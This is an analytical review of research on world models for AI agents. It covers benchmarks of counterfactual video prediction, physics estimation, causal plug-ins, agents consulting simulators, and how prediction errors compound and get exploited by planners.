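1. The judge watches the gentle video alone. The car slows smoothly, nothing warps and the street stays put, so the video passes all three individual checks.
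2. The judge watches the hard video alone. Stopping from 50 km/h in 24 metres is brisk enough to pass for hard braking, so this video passes too.
3. The judge compares them. The backgrounds match, so the pair passes on environment. But the two actions look alike, the car's path is the same in both, and so is the stopping distance. The pair fails on adherence, physics and outcome.

The model scores 100% on the individual checks and 25% on the paired ones. HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open-source generator, has a similar gap in its physics scores on the benchmark's 18 pairs about braking force. The judge accepted the physics in 89% of the individual videos but in none of the pairs, and only one pair ended with the right difference in outcome. However, only 44% of the individual videos showed the requested action.

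The best paired average across the whole benchmark was 51.7%, from xAI's Grok Imagine, followed by Google's Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. These scores overstate how well the models predict the effects of a change, because a model can pass the environment criterion by changing nothing. A model that returned the same video twice would normally pass that criterion and fail the others, scoring 25%, only slightly below the open-source average. On the outcome criterion alone, Grok Imagine scored 45% and the open-source models averaged about 13%.

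Pairs like the one above, where each video looks flawless and only the comparison reveals the fault, appear to be rare, although Cai and colleagues emphasize them most. The nine models produced 2,871 pairs, and in 314 of them both videos passed every individual check. Only 8.3% of those 314, or about 26 pairs, failed on outcome, compared with 2,159 outcome failures overall. Nearly every pair that failed on outcome therefore had a visible defect in at least one video. In about half of the outcome failures, an earlier fault had already ruled out the right result, typically because the requested action never happened. So the main, more basic problem is that the generators often don't carry out the requested change at all. Comparing pairs is still worthwhile, since a benchmark that checked only for realistic motion would have rated HunyuanVideo's braking highly.

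### Which changes models get right

The models' success depends heavily on what changes. The figures below are the share of pairs that passed on outcome.

| What changes | Example | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Gentle or hard braking | 40.4% | 75.0% |
| Position | Gripper closes on the object or beside it | 30.9% | 60.0% |
| Material or medium | Rigid block or sponge | 23.9% | 66.7% |
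| Obstacles and mass | Clear road or a traffic cone | 15.5% | 53.3% |
| Timing | Gripper closes after or before reaching the object | 15.3% | 25.6% |
| Surface friction | Dry or icy road | 14.2% | 41.4% |

Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to visible changes. Changing how hard a car accelerates alters the whole video, and the average outcome score on those pairs was 75%. Changing an object's mass may not alter the first frame, since a light cup and a heavy one can look identical, and the average score on those pairs was 7%.

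This explanation fits mass well but friction less well. When a real starting frame contradicted the prompt, such as a sunny road for "icy", Cai and colleagues edited the frame to match. In one of their examples, a car brakes hard on a dry road in one video and on a frozen road in the other. The generator drew the snow correctly, but the car stopped in about the same distance on both roads. A planner using this generator would have a version of the delivery company's problem, even though the ice, which the company's records left out, is visible here.

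Familiarity may explain more than visibility does. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in all 14 pairs about how hard a car accelerates and in 14 of the 18 about how hard it brakes, but it failed all 18 pairs about how braking changes the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one example of this kind of failure, a car that should have dropped back from the taxi in front got closer to it. A model that had learned how braking works in general would probably do reasonably well on both sets of braking pairs, so Grok Imagine seems more likely to have learned the scenes separately.

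The paid models beat the open-source ones by 23 points on force, averaged over all four criteria, but by only 6 on timing, so any advantages they have in size and data have helped little with timing. In one pair, a robot gripper closes either around a marker or in mid-air before reaching it, but the generated arm picks up the marker both times.

### Getting the direction right and the amount wrong

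What-If World gives credit for an outcome that differs in the right direction. A planner often needs the amount too, because if it knows only that hard braking shortens the stop, it can't work out when to start braking. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured amounts. They filmed objects falling and flying, a steel block sliding down ramps covered in different materials, and a steel ball sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey. They gave a model the start of each film, had it generate the rest, and calculated the gravity, friction or viscosity implied by the generated motion. They used software to track the object, so the score doesn't depend on an AI judge.

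For gravity, they fit a quadratic curve to the object's position over time and read off the acceleration. For friction, they get the acceleration $a$ in the same way and combine it with the angle of the ramp, $\theta$:

$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}.$$

The method gave 9.78 m/s² for free fall in the real films, against a true value of 9.81, so the measurement itself seems sound.

The generated objects mostly followed the right kind of path, but at the wrong speed. Dropped objects fell straight down and thrown objects flew in an arc. In simulated scenes of free fall, Kling 3.0 produced an average gravity of 5.8 m/s² and Runway Gen-4.5 produced 1.2. CogVideoX's average was slightly negative, meaning that its objects accelerated upwards on average. The smaller version of Nvidia's Cosmos-2 did much better on real footage, with an average of 8.9, but its results varied widely from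 clip to clip (±4.8), and its average fell to 4.3 in simulated scenes.

Cosmos-2's estimate of gravity halves between real and simulated scenes, and that of its successor, Cosmos-2.5, more than doubles, from 4.8 to 10.5. So neither model has learned gravity as a constant. The figures also don't support Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that models perform similarly on real and simulated scenes.

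Errors in gravity are partly excusable in generators that start from a single image, because the image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A clip that plays at half speed will show a quarter of true gravity even if everything else in it is right. That may be acceptable in a film, but not for a robot. A glass that slides off a table one metre high hits the floor after 0.45 seconds, while a robot relying on a model with gravity at 4.3 m/s² would calculate that it had 0.68 seconds to catch it.

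WorldBench also reports a more favourable result on friction than What-If World does. Upadhyay and colleagues checked how often a model gave one material a higher friction value than another. Most models reliably ranked rubber above plastic, but they were less reliable on closer pairs and did little better than chance on the three liquids. The ranking of rubber and plastic is some evidence that changing the surface changes the prediction correctly, but it could partly be an artefact of the formula. A block needs a steeper ramp to start sliding on rubber than on plastic. If the rubber ramps were steeper, a model that ignored the material and always generated an acceleration of 1 m/s² would still rank rubber above plastic, because the formula gives a friction value of 1.03 on a 50-degree ramp and 0.26 on a 20-degree one.

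The other half of WorldBench uses 469 videos, most of them simulated, to test broader concepts, such as whether hidden objects continue to exist and whether objects hold one another up. Upadhyay and colleagues compare each object's outline in the generated video with its true outline, dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. An object displaced by half its width scores about 0.33. One version of Cosmos-1 averaged 0.45 over 33 frames of simulated video and 0.26 over 121 frames, so errors build up as the video gets longer. Models handled a ball rolling down a ramp well but had more trouble when it reached a block at the bottom. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this difference to how often each event appears in training videos.

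Predicting what follows a change is a stricter test than IntPhys 2 (2025), a benchmark in which a model picks the realistic video out of two. A model may recognise that a ball shouldn't vanish behind a pillar but be unable to predict when it will come out on the other side. An agent that plans by rollout needs to make that kind of prediction.

### Missing rules or failure to apply them

A wrong prediction can mean that a model lacks the relevant rule or that it fails to apply it. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by stating the correct result in Grok Imagine's prompts, for example that the gap to the vehicle ahead should grow. The outcome score rose from 45% to 52%, a smaller gain than expected if the model's difficulty lay in working out consequences. Much of the failure therefore lies in producing a video that shows the stated result, so a low score on What-If World is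 weaker evidence of missing causal knowledge than it first appears.

Using a computer program as the world avoids the problem of video. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) turns projects in Scratch, a visual programming language, into 892 prediction problems and tests seven language models on them. Running a project again with one thing changed gives the correct answer to each problem.

In Lin and Zhang's main example, a player catches falling apples in a basket. The basket is at position 208, the score is 7, and the player presses the right arrow.

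1. The program adds 40 to the basket's position, which would make 248, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240.
2. The basket now touches an apple, so the program deletes the apple and raises the score to 8.
3. It also sends a message that an apple has been caught, and a penguin elsewhere on the screen changes costume in response.

Only 6 of the 496 values that describe the game have changed, so a prediction that copies the old state is 98.8% accurate. Lin and Zhang give credit only when a model names a value that changes and gets the new value right, which means that copying scores zero. The score, known as F1, combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted.

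Lin and Zhang generated simple Scratch projects to test the models. When the models saw the current state and the action but not the program, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on these projects, Kimi K3 27.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 14.0%, while the other four scored 5% or less. All seven models scored zero on projects by real Scratch users.

The test that produced the zero was close to unfair, because nobody can know how far an arrow key moves the basket in an unfamiliar game without seeing the program or playing the game first. Lin and Zhang also have no human scores for comparison. Their more informative test showed the models the whole program, though only for the simple projects. Scores rose by between 22 and 52 points, so missing rules had been a large part of the problem. But the best model, now GPT-5.6 Sol, still reached only 55.4%, and it lost the remaining 45 points by failing to apply rules included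 in the prompt. These percentages come from only 17 problems, so the order of the models means little, but their shortfall from 100% is harder to dismiss.

Errors also accumulate, especially in hidden values such as the score or a counter that never appears on screen. After 20 actions, the models still predicted 88% to 95% of all values correctly, but only 76% to 88% of the hidden ones. If a model misses an apple early on, its predicted score stays one too low, and if the game speeds up at ten points, the model will predict the wrong speed from that moment.

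Lin and Zhang note that an agent with access to a Scratch program and the Scratch software could simply run the program and get every answer right. Where an exact simulator exists, it makes little sense to have a language model imitate it. Kitchens and roads have no exact simulator, which is why people want learned world models.

### Counterfactuals, and building causal structure in

Most of the tests so far cover interventions. Scratch also allows counterfactual questions in something close to Pearl's sense, because one can replay an actual run with one thing changed and everything else fixed, including the random numbers. Lin and Zhang put 160 such questions to the models. The change affected the outcome in 33 of them and made no difference in the other 127.

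No model did well both when the alteration changed the outcome and when it didn't. Kimi K3 had the best score on changed outcomes, 40%, but recognised only 37% of the unchanged ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised all of the unchanged outcomes but scored 20% on the changed ones. Opus 5 was more balanced, with 34% on changed outcomes and 86% on unchanged ones. A planner based on a model like Kimi K3 would plan for effects that don't exist, while one based on a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash would miss effects that do. An average over all 160 questions would favour models like DeepSeek V4 Flash, because most alterations didn't change the outcome.

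Engineers might do better by building causal structure into the model instead of hoping it emerges. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, tried this with small latent world models, training each in three stages. First, they trained the encoder and predictor to forecast the next latent state, as usual. Then they froze both and trained a new module between them, which rearranged the latent state into variables connected in a causal graph. Finally, they froze the encoder and the new module and retrained the predictor on the rearranged state.

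A causal graph of this kind must not contain loops, so training in the second stage includes a penalty for them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAG}} = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{A \odot A}\right) - d.$$

Here $A$ is a table giving the strength of the arrow from each variable to every other, $A \odot A$ squares every entry, and $d$ is the number of variables. The first term adds up the loops of every length, weighted by the strength of their arrows, and the penalty is zero only when there are no loops. A zero penalty therefore guarantees a graph without loops, but the graph may still be wrong. To help find the right one, the second stage also pushes the variables to match the simulator's true state, such as the positions and velocities of the objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would rarely have.

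Ding and colleagues tested eight world models with and without the module in four simulated domains: three bodies attracting one another by gravity, flat shapes, cubes, and a simplified chemistry task. They altered the state, for instance by changing a body's velocity, and simulated what would follow. The model then had to pick the simulated outcome from a list of candidates.

The unmodified models show that a model can predict ordinary outcomes well and still fail to predict the effects of an intervention. One of them, based on a graph network, picked the correct next state in the gravity domain 98% of the time without an intervention, but only 11% of the time after one. Its other ranking score implies that when it was wrong, it nearly always ranked the correct future second. The future it ranked first was most likely the one without the intervention, which would mean that it identified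 the right scene but missed the change.

With the module, the same model's score after interventions rose from 11% to 41%. Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 102.5% in the gravity domain, which is the mean of eight relative gains. The average score in that domain rose from about 12% to 24%. Across all four domains, the module raised 21 of the 32 scores, left one unchanged and lowered ten, including a chemistry score that fell from 53% to 36%.

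It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the causal module. In a separate experiment on one of the gravity models, the full method raised the score from 11.5% to 31%. When Ding and colleagues bypassed the causal module and kept the rest of the training procedure, the score was still 27.7%, so the staged training, or something else in the procedure, accounts for most of the gain. In the main comparison, the same type of model reached only 15% with the module, which suggests that details of training matter at least as much as the causal graph. These results are encouraging for improving counterfactual predictions, but they only weakly support the claim that explicit causal structure produces the improvement.

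### How far the results carry over to agents

The nine systems in What-If World take instructions in words. A world model inside a robot or a car usually takes commands as numbers, such as brake pressure or the angle of a joint, and learns from recordings of what those commands did. An instruction like "brake hard" is less precise, and Cai and colleagues did not adapt any of the generators to the task. Their results are direct evidence against using general video generators as robot simulators, which several companies hope to do. They are much weaker evidence about a model that has learned from one arm's motor commands, and Cai and colleagues leave open how well their scores predict performance in use. ScratchWorld provides even less evidence about such a model, because the language models it tested were not trained to predict what happens in Scratch games.

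The AI judge is a smaller worry. It agreed with human labels on 82% of 421 samples, and humans agreed with one another 84% of the time. The judge is too noisy to separate Grok Imagine from Veo 3.1, especially as each generator made only one video per prompt. But judging errors can't account for a score of 14% on friction, and WorldBench found large errors without using an AI judge.

The experiments of Ding and colleagues are the closest to world-model-based agents because their predictors work on latent states and take actions as input. The gap between 98% and 11% therefore suggests that the problem isn't confined to video generators. However, the interventions in those experiments changed the state of the world, whereas an agent choosing between its own actions may mostly need to predict the effects of changes like those in its training.

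How much harm a wrong prediction does depends on the choice the agent faces. Suppose a car's planner used the model from the braking example, which predicts a 24-metre stop however hard the car brakes, and a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The model predicts a safe stop under both gentle and hard braking, so the planner picks gentle braking because it is more comfortable for the passengers. With gentle braking, the real car would need 48 metres to stop. If the pedestrian were 60 metres away, the planner would make the same choice from the same wrong prediction, but the car would stop in time.

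## Do agents act better when they can consult a world model?

Agents usually act better with a world model if their designers make consulting it part of the decision procedure or train the agents to consult it. General-purpose models that can choose when to consult a simulator have mostly not benefited from it. Several did worse, even when the simulator was an exact copy of their environment.

An agent can also benefit from a world model that is used only during training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) sorts methods by whether the world model stays in the finished agent. Dreamer uses the model's rollouts only to train the policy and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, so the finished agent doesn't keep the world model. An agent that does keep it can look ahead from its current situation.

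### Planning with generated video

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether video generators help agents act in simulated homes and with a simulated robot arm. The agent plans in a fixed cycle:

1. A proposal policy, such as a vision-language model, suggests several plans.
2. A converter turns each plan into the input that the generator accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions.
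3. The generator produces the views that the agent would have under each plan.
4. A scoring step picks the best plan. The agent carries out the plan or its first part, observes the result and starts again.

The table compares a vision-language model acting alone with the same model inside this cycle. The last column gives the range across the generators tested.

| Task | Alone | With a world model |
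|---|---|---|
| Identify an object that is half hidden or at an awkward angle (551 episodes) | 50.3% | 55.4–64.8% |
| Reach the place that a photograph shows (144 episodes) | 35.4% | 36.1–46.5% |
| Explore a home and answer a question about it (184 questions) | 45.7 | 45.7–48.6 |
| Grasp and place objects with a robot arm (200 episodes) | 44.5% | 44.0–46.5% |

All 17 generators and variants improved object recognition, and the best one also cut the average number of steps from 6.2 to 4.1. In recognition and question answering, the agent also used the generated views as evidence for its answer, so these tasks don't test planning alone. In the navigation task, the world model only guided movement, so the 11-point gain there (16 more successes in 144 episodes) is the best evidence that looking ahead improved decisions.

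World models barely helped the robot arm. The best one added 4 successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint, which fits the poor results on friction and mass in What-If World.

Weaker proposal policies gained much more. A simple hand-written navigation rule reached its goal in 2.1% of episodes alone and 22.9% with a world model. For the arm, a policy trained to generate movements from three-dimensional scenes rose from 24.0% to 44.7%. But even with the world model, the navigation rule did much worse than the vision-language model acting alone, and the arm policy only matched it, so on these two tasks the world model mostly compensated for a poor policy. Some of the gain may also come from proposing several plans and choosing between them, since the comparison adds the whole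 planning cycle to the policy, not just the world model.

### What a planner needs from its world model

How attractive a generator's video looked was a poor guide to how useful it was. Zhang and colleagues found that success in object recognition rose with controllability, which they measure by how closely the generated view matches the view the agent gets when it performs the action. This measures accuracy as much as how well a generator follows commands, so the finding is less surprising than it sounds. It also doesn't easily explain why Runway Gen-4, a commercial model, had the best recognition score. Runway Gen-4 took its instructions as text and had no extra training for the task, yet it beat every generator that Zhang and colleagues had adapted.

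Further training on recordings of actions and the views that followed, taken from homes not used in the tests, raised the open-source generator Wan2.1 from 58.3% to 62.6% in recognition and from 38.2% to 45.1% in navigation. With the same kind of training, Stable Video Diffusion, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% in recognition, ahead of the 59.5% that the much larger Wan2.2 scored without it. But a smaller version of Wan2.2 gained less than a point in recognition and nothing in navigation.

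Simulating more futures helped at least as much as training on more data. When Stable Video Diffusion went from about 3 rollouts per episode to 11, recognition rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Increasing its extra training from 400 examples to 80,000 raised the score by only about 4 points. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, notes that the number of futures to explore grows exponentially with search depth. An agent with four possible actions at each step has 4 futures to compare one step ahead and 1,024 five steps ahead.

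### Training an agent to consult the model

*WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) trained agents to operate Android phones and let them consult a world model while reasoning. The world model takes a screenshot and a proposed action, such as tapping a button, and writes code for a web page that shows the predicted next screen. A browser renders this code as an image for the agent, which can then commit to the action or try another. The world model also replaced the phone throughout training, so the agents practised without a real Android system.

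The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 22.4% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of multi-step phone tasks. When it followed a fixed procedure of proposing actions, simulating them and selecting one, it completed 28.7% without any training. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 tasks, the agent reached 39.8%. A smaller version of the model scored 15.2%, 20.6% and 29.5% under the same three conditions.

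The reward in training has a term that teaches the agent how often to simulate. It depends on how an attempt's number of calls to the world model compares with the average over several attempts at the same task. If the average is 4 calls, the term works out as follows:

| Result | 2 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Failure | −0.55 | −0.10 |

The reward is higher when a successful agent has simulated little or a failing agent has simulated a lot. This avoids rewarding every call to the world model, which would teach the agent to simulate pointlessly.

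It's unclear how much of the improvement from 28.7% to 39.8% comes from consulting the world model more skilfully, because the trained agent had also practised 2,000 phone tasks. UI-R1, an agent trained with similar reinforcement learning but no world model, scored 30.8%. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though UI-R1 is a separate project and its training may differ in other ways.

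Other groups have also trained agents with world models. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) lets the agent vary how many steps it looks ahead, and reports significant gains over competing methods. In one version, the agent learns to choose the number of steps together with the action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what software environments will return, and reports that it works as a simulator for training agents. When such a simulator imitates a search engine, it has the answer the agent is looking for, so it must write search results that don't give the answer away.

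### Giving agents a perfect simulator

When a planner fails, a faulty world model is usually a possible explanation. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) rules it out. The study gave nine vision-language models four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some mistakes in these tasks are permanent, such as falling through the ice, which ends the game, or pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck.

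At each turn, the agent chose an action and decided whether to perform it or simulate it. For a simulation, the software copied the current state, applied the action to the copy and returned the resulting images. Because the copy followed the same rules as the environment, a poor world model cannot explain any failure in these tasks.

Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first it was not told about the simulator, in the second it could use the simulator at any time, and in the third it was told to simulate each action before performing it. The table gives average success over the four tasks and the share of episodes in which the agent called the simulator at least once when doing so was optional.

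| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with an optional call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
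| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |

Some losses exceeded the 5% maximum given in the abstract. When the simulator was optional, Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 6. GPT-5-mini lost 25 when simulation was compulsory. The reported rates imply about 680 episodes per model and condition, so chance could move an average by two or three points. The small gains of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are therefore weak evidence of improvement. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the losses of four points or more in six of the nine models.

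A second set of experiments used questions about images, such as how objects in a photograph are positioned relative to one another. A photograph can't be copied and run forward like a game, so the simulator was Wan2.1, which generated video from the agent's written request. The paper's most quoted figure, that some agents call the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, comes from these experiments. Five of the nine models did so, and GPT-5 never called it. Access to the simulator changed average accuracy by no more than about a point.

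An agent that ignores an unhelpful video generator may not be making a mistake. Replacing Wan2.1 with the stronger Wan2.2 hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Qian and colleagues argue from this that the generator's quality was not the problem. But GPT-5 had not called the generator on these questions, and GPT-5-mini had called it on about 1% of them, so even a perfect generator could hardly have made a difference. The tasks that give agents an exact copy of the environment are much better evidence that agents misuse foresight.

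The models are also dated, and newer ones may well do better. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Qian and colleagues left out Gemini and Claude because of the cost.

### Why perfect foresight did not help

Part of the loss probably comes from the rules of the experiment. Episodes could last at most 15 turns, and as Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. An agent that must simulate every action before taking it would therefore need 16 turns to finish an eight-action task. When required to simulate, GPT-4o-mini used an average of 14.4 turns per episode and spent 12.3 of them on simulations. That left it about two real actions, so its 4% success rate is weak evidence of whether it understood what it saw.

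The turn limit can't explain every drop in success. On the frozen lake, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate fell from 59% to 39% when simulation was compulsory, even though it used only 6 of its 15 turns on average. GPT-5 was the exception, succeeding on the same task in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% with optional access and 91% when it had to simulate. A single simulation shows whether the ice will hold, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, seems to have been able to use that information.

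Qian and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing runs of the same task with and without the simulator. GPT-4o labelled the causes, and its main label matched a human's in 82% of 60 cases. In the four tasks with an exact copy, agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. In the image questions, vague requests led to ambiguous videos, which confused the agent further. Agents also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured, and a plausible video of a wrong guess made them more confident in it. According to the abstract, the rate of misuse of predicted rollouts was about 15%.

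Their finding that agents that simulated more succeeded less is weaker evidence. Hard puzzles probably cause both more simulation and more failure, just as ice caused both slow driving and collisions in the delivery company's records. The compulsory condition avoids this problem because the experimenter decides whether the agent simulates. However, the turn limit complicates the result.

Qian and colleagues rewrote the prompt to favour the simulator and kept only examples that used it, but GPT-4o's use of the simulator on the robot-arm tasks rose only from 12.9% to 13.7% of episodes. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 successful examples had a little more effect. Its use of the simulator rose by about 13%, and its success on the frozen lake rose from 45% to 48%, but it didn't improve on a set of image questions outside its training. Han and Qian got their larger gains from reinforcement learning,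 in which the agent learns from the results of its own decisions about when to simulate.

### Causal models for agents that use software tools

Song and Cai tested whether the kind of world model matters. They built Causal Compose to avoid the error their theorem predicts for models fitted to past records. The system treats each software service as a separate module and learns which modules affect which others. When the agent acts on one service, the system records what changes elsewhere and how long the change takes. It then checks over repeated trials whether the same response follows.

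The system keeps a link between two services once a trial has confirmed it. If each link gets at least $N$ trials, the probability of missing any true link is at most

$$|E|\,e^{-Nqr},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of true links, $q$ the lowest probability that the action happens in a trial, and $r$ the lowest probability that the system then detects the response. For example, with 10 links, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, 27 trials per link bring the risk below 5%. The theorem doesn't limit the number of false links. A rule that accepts a link after one confirmation could collect more of these as the trials accumulate, unless the check itself is strict.

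When the agent proposes an action, Causal Compose checks whether the preconditions hold and predicts the effects on the other services. If a precondition isn't met or the effects conflict, the agent has to revise the action. After each action, the system compares the prediction with the result and passes any difference on to the next decision.

Song and Cai compared it with other world models on household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

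| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Past sequences of events | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Observed transitions between states | 33.6 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| Correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| Local information only | 38.1 | 33.3 | 18.2 |
| Closeness in time | 38.8 | 42.8 | 23.5 |
| True causal links supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

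On the household chores, agents did worse with any of the five non-causal world models than with no world model. Song and Cai emphasise Causal Compose's 12-point gain over the sequence model, but its 8-point gain over having no world model is more relevant to an engineer deciding whether to add one. On the customer-service tasks, the non-causal models had mixed effects, and Causal Compose again came first.

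With the true causal links, the agent completed 57 of the 134 household tasks, barely more than the 56 it completed with no world model. Causal Compose did better even though it had to discover the links, so much of its advantage probably comes from the checks and feedback around each action. How the agent receives the information also matters. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the same true links. But Song and Cai give no figure for highlighting without the links, and it might also help an agent that has no world model.

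The gains were small in two other environments. On APIBank, where agents call software functions, success rose from 3.6% with the sequence model to 4.6% with discovered causal links and 5.7% with the true ones. The discovered links gave a relative gain of 29%, but the agent still failed more than 95% of the tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science exercises, the score rose from 14.8 to 17.7, though the agent needed 42% fewer calls to the language model.

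Song and Cai support the theory more directly with an artificial environment in which they could control the strength of the hidden common cause. As they increased it, the sequence model's squared error rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal links stayed at 0.04. In a separate test, the causal model's advantage roughly halved when the recorded actions revealed more about the hidden cause. These results confirm the mechanism, but the environment was designed to contain it.

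The agent results need more caution. Song and Cai don't name the language model behind the agents or give confidence intervals for the main comparisons. They ask readers to treat such results as diagnostic tests rather than precise rankings. Many of the customer-service scores are multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests that some of those runs had only 21 tasks. With 21 tasks, the shop agent's improvement from 38.1% to 54.9% would be a difference of three or four tasks.

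### Having a world model and using it

The agents with the most accurate world model in these experiments were among those that gained least. Zhang and colleagues' navigation agents reached their goals more often with imperfect video predictions, while most of Qian and colleagues' agents did worse with perfect predictions. The tasks differ, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested in both kinds of experiment. It gained 6 points on phone tasks when a fixed procedure made it propose actions, simulate them and select one, but it gained nothing on average when it could choose whether to call an exact simulator.

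Requiring agents to simulate took away most of their choice about when to do it, and the results got worse. Poor decisions about when to simulate therefore don't seem to fully explain the problem. A planner also determines how predictions are used, because it scores every simulated plan and carries out the best one. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the simulated result is only added to the agent's record of what has happened so far. The agent doesn't have to simulate an alternative, and it can ignore the result.

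Suppose an agent playing Sokoban is about to push a box left, into a corner. A planner would simulate pushing it left, right and up, and score the left push lowest because the box could never leave the corner. An agent without that procedure may simulate only the left push, see that it moves the box closer to its target, and go ahead. Both agents receive a correct prediction about the left push, but only the planner is certain to compare it with other moves.

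Qian and colleagues themselves recommend something close to a planner, in which an agent forms several hypotheses, simulates each and keeps the one that best fits its observations. Vision-language models may do this better than they did when free to choose whether to consult the world model, since they can serve as both proposer and scorer in Zhang and colleagues' cycle.

Fixed planners run simulations even when the right action is obvious, and they can choose only from the plans proposed to them. An agent that had learned when to simulate and which alternatives to try could in principle avoid both problems. That is the hope behind WM-R1 and Imagine-then-Plan. A fair test would use the same language model in three setups: an agent free to decide when to simulate, an agent trained to make that decision, and a fixed planner. All three would share a simulator that predicts outcomes exactly,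 and only real actions would count toward the turn limit.

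## Do results inside a learned simulation hold in the real world?

Trials on real robots are slow and expensive, and somebody usually has to reset the scene after each one. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should therefore do most of their training and testing inside a world model, and act in the real world only occasionally to collect data and check the results.

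Hand-coded simulators serve the same purpose, but policies trained in them often do worse on a real robot because the simulator's images and physics don't quite match reality. Roboticists call this drop the sim-to-real gap. A world model trained on real recordings might narrow the gap by capturing details that programmers didn't think to include.

The best learned simulators can now be used to distinguish better robot policies from worse ones, at least on tasks like those in their training data. But their predicted success rates can be wrong by ten percentage points or more, and there is almost no public evidence on whether their predicted accident rates are accurate.

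### How errors compound

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance that a 100-step rollout is right throughout is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The model predicts each state from its own previous output, so one error can make every later state wrong. The model errs on only 1% of steps when it starts from a correct state, but if we count every state from the first error onwards as wrong, an average of 37 of the 100 predicted states are wrong.

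If the agent looks at the world every 10 steps and restarts its prediction from what it sees, the average number of wrong states falls from 37 to about 5. If it looks after every step, only about 1 of its 100 next-step predictions is wrong. It can still plan 10 steps ahead, because the plan has a 90% chance of being right throughout and the agent will replace the doubtful later steps before it reaches them. But replanning can't undo a mistake such as a wrongly predicted push that sends a glass off the table and breaks it.

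In practice, a world model's errors are not independent. Some disappear, as when a model misjudges where a ball lands in a bowl but correctly predicts that it ends up at the bottom. Others persist, as when a glass goes behind a jug and never reappears in the model's predictions. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on long simulated tasks, its robot world model's average squared error per pixel roughly doubled between 200 and 300 frames. The study left out tasks that needed more than 300 frames.

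An agent that plans with a world model gets regular corrections from the real world, but a policy trained or tested entirely inside one does not. Only the first image is real, and the model predicts every later image from its earlier predictions. For these uses, the 37% calculation is more accurate than the one with replanning.

### How planners exploit errors

Prediction errors do more damage when a planner searches for the option that looks best. If all the plans it compares are equally good, and each predicted score contains an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score will tend to belong to the plan with the most favorable error. On average, the top score will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and about 2.5 with 100. For example, if every plan really succeeds 50% of the time and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the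 top plan's predicted success rate will average about 65% with 10 plans and 75% with 100, but its actual success rate will still be 50%.

The planner in this example is overconfident, but this does no harm because the plans are equally good. Overconfidence does hurt when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose a robot arm can choose between 10 familiar pushes, which succeed 60% of the time, and 100 unfamiliar ones, which succeed 50% of the time. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for the familiar pushes and 10 points for the unfamiliar ones. The best familiar push will appear to succeed about 63% of the time and the best unfamiliar one about 75%, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar push and do worse than if it had only the familiar ones to choose from.

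Researchers call this model exploitation. Agents in World-in-World recognised more objects when they simulated more futures, so exploitation doesn't always outweigh the benefits of searching. But the risk grows with the amount of search, and training a policy inside a world model involves a lot of searching. Reinforcement learning tries thousands of variations and reinforces whatever the model scores highly. If the model always makes the same mistake about some movement, the policy can learn to rely on that movement.

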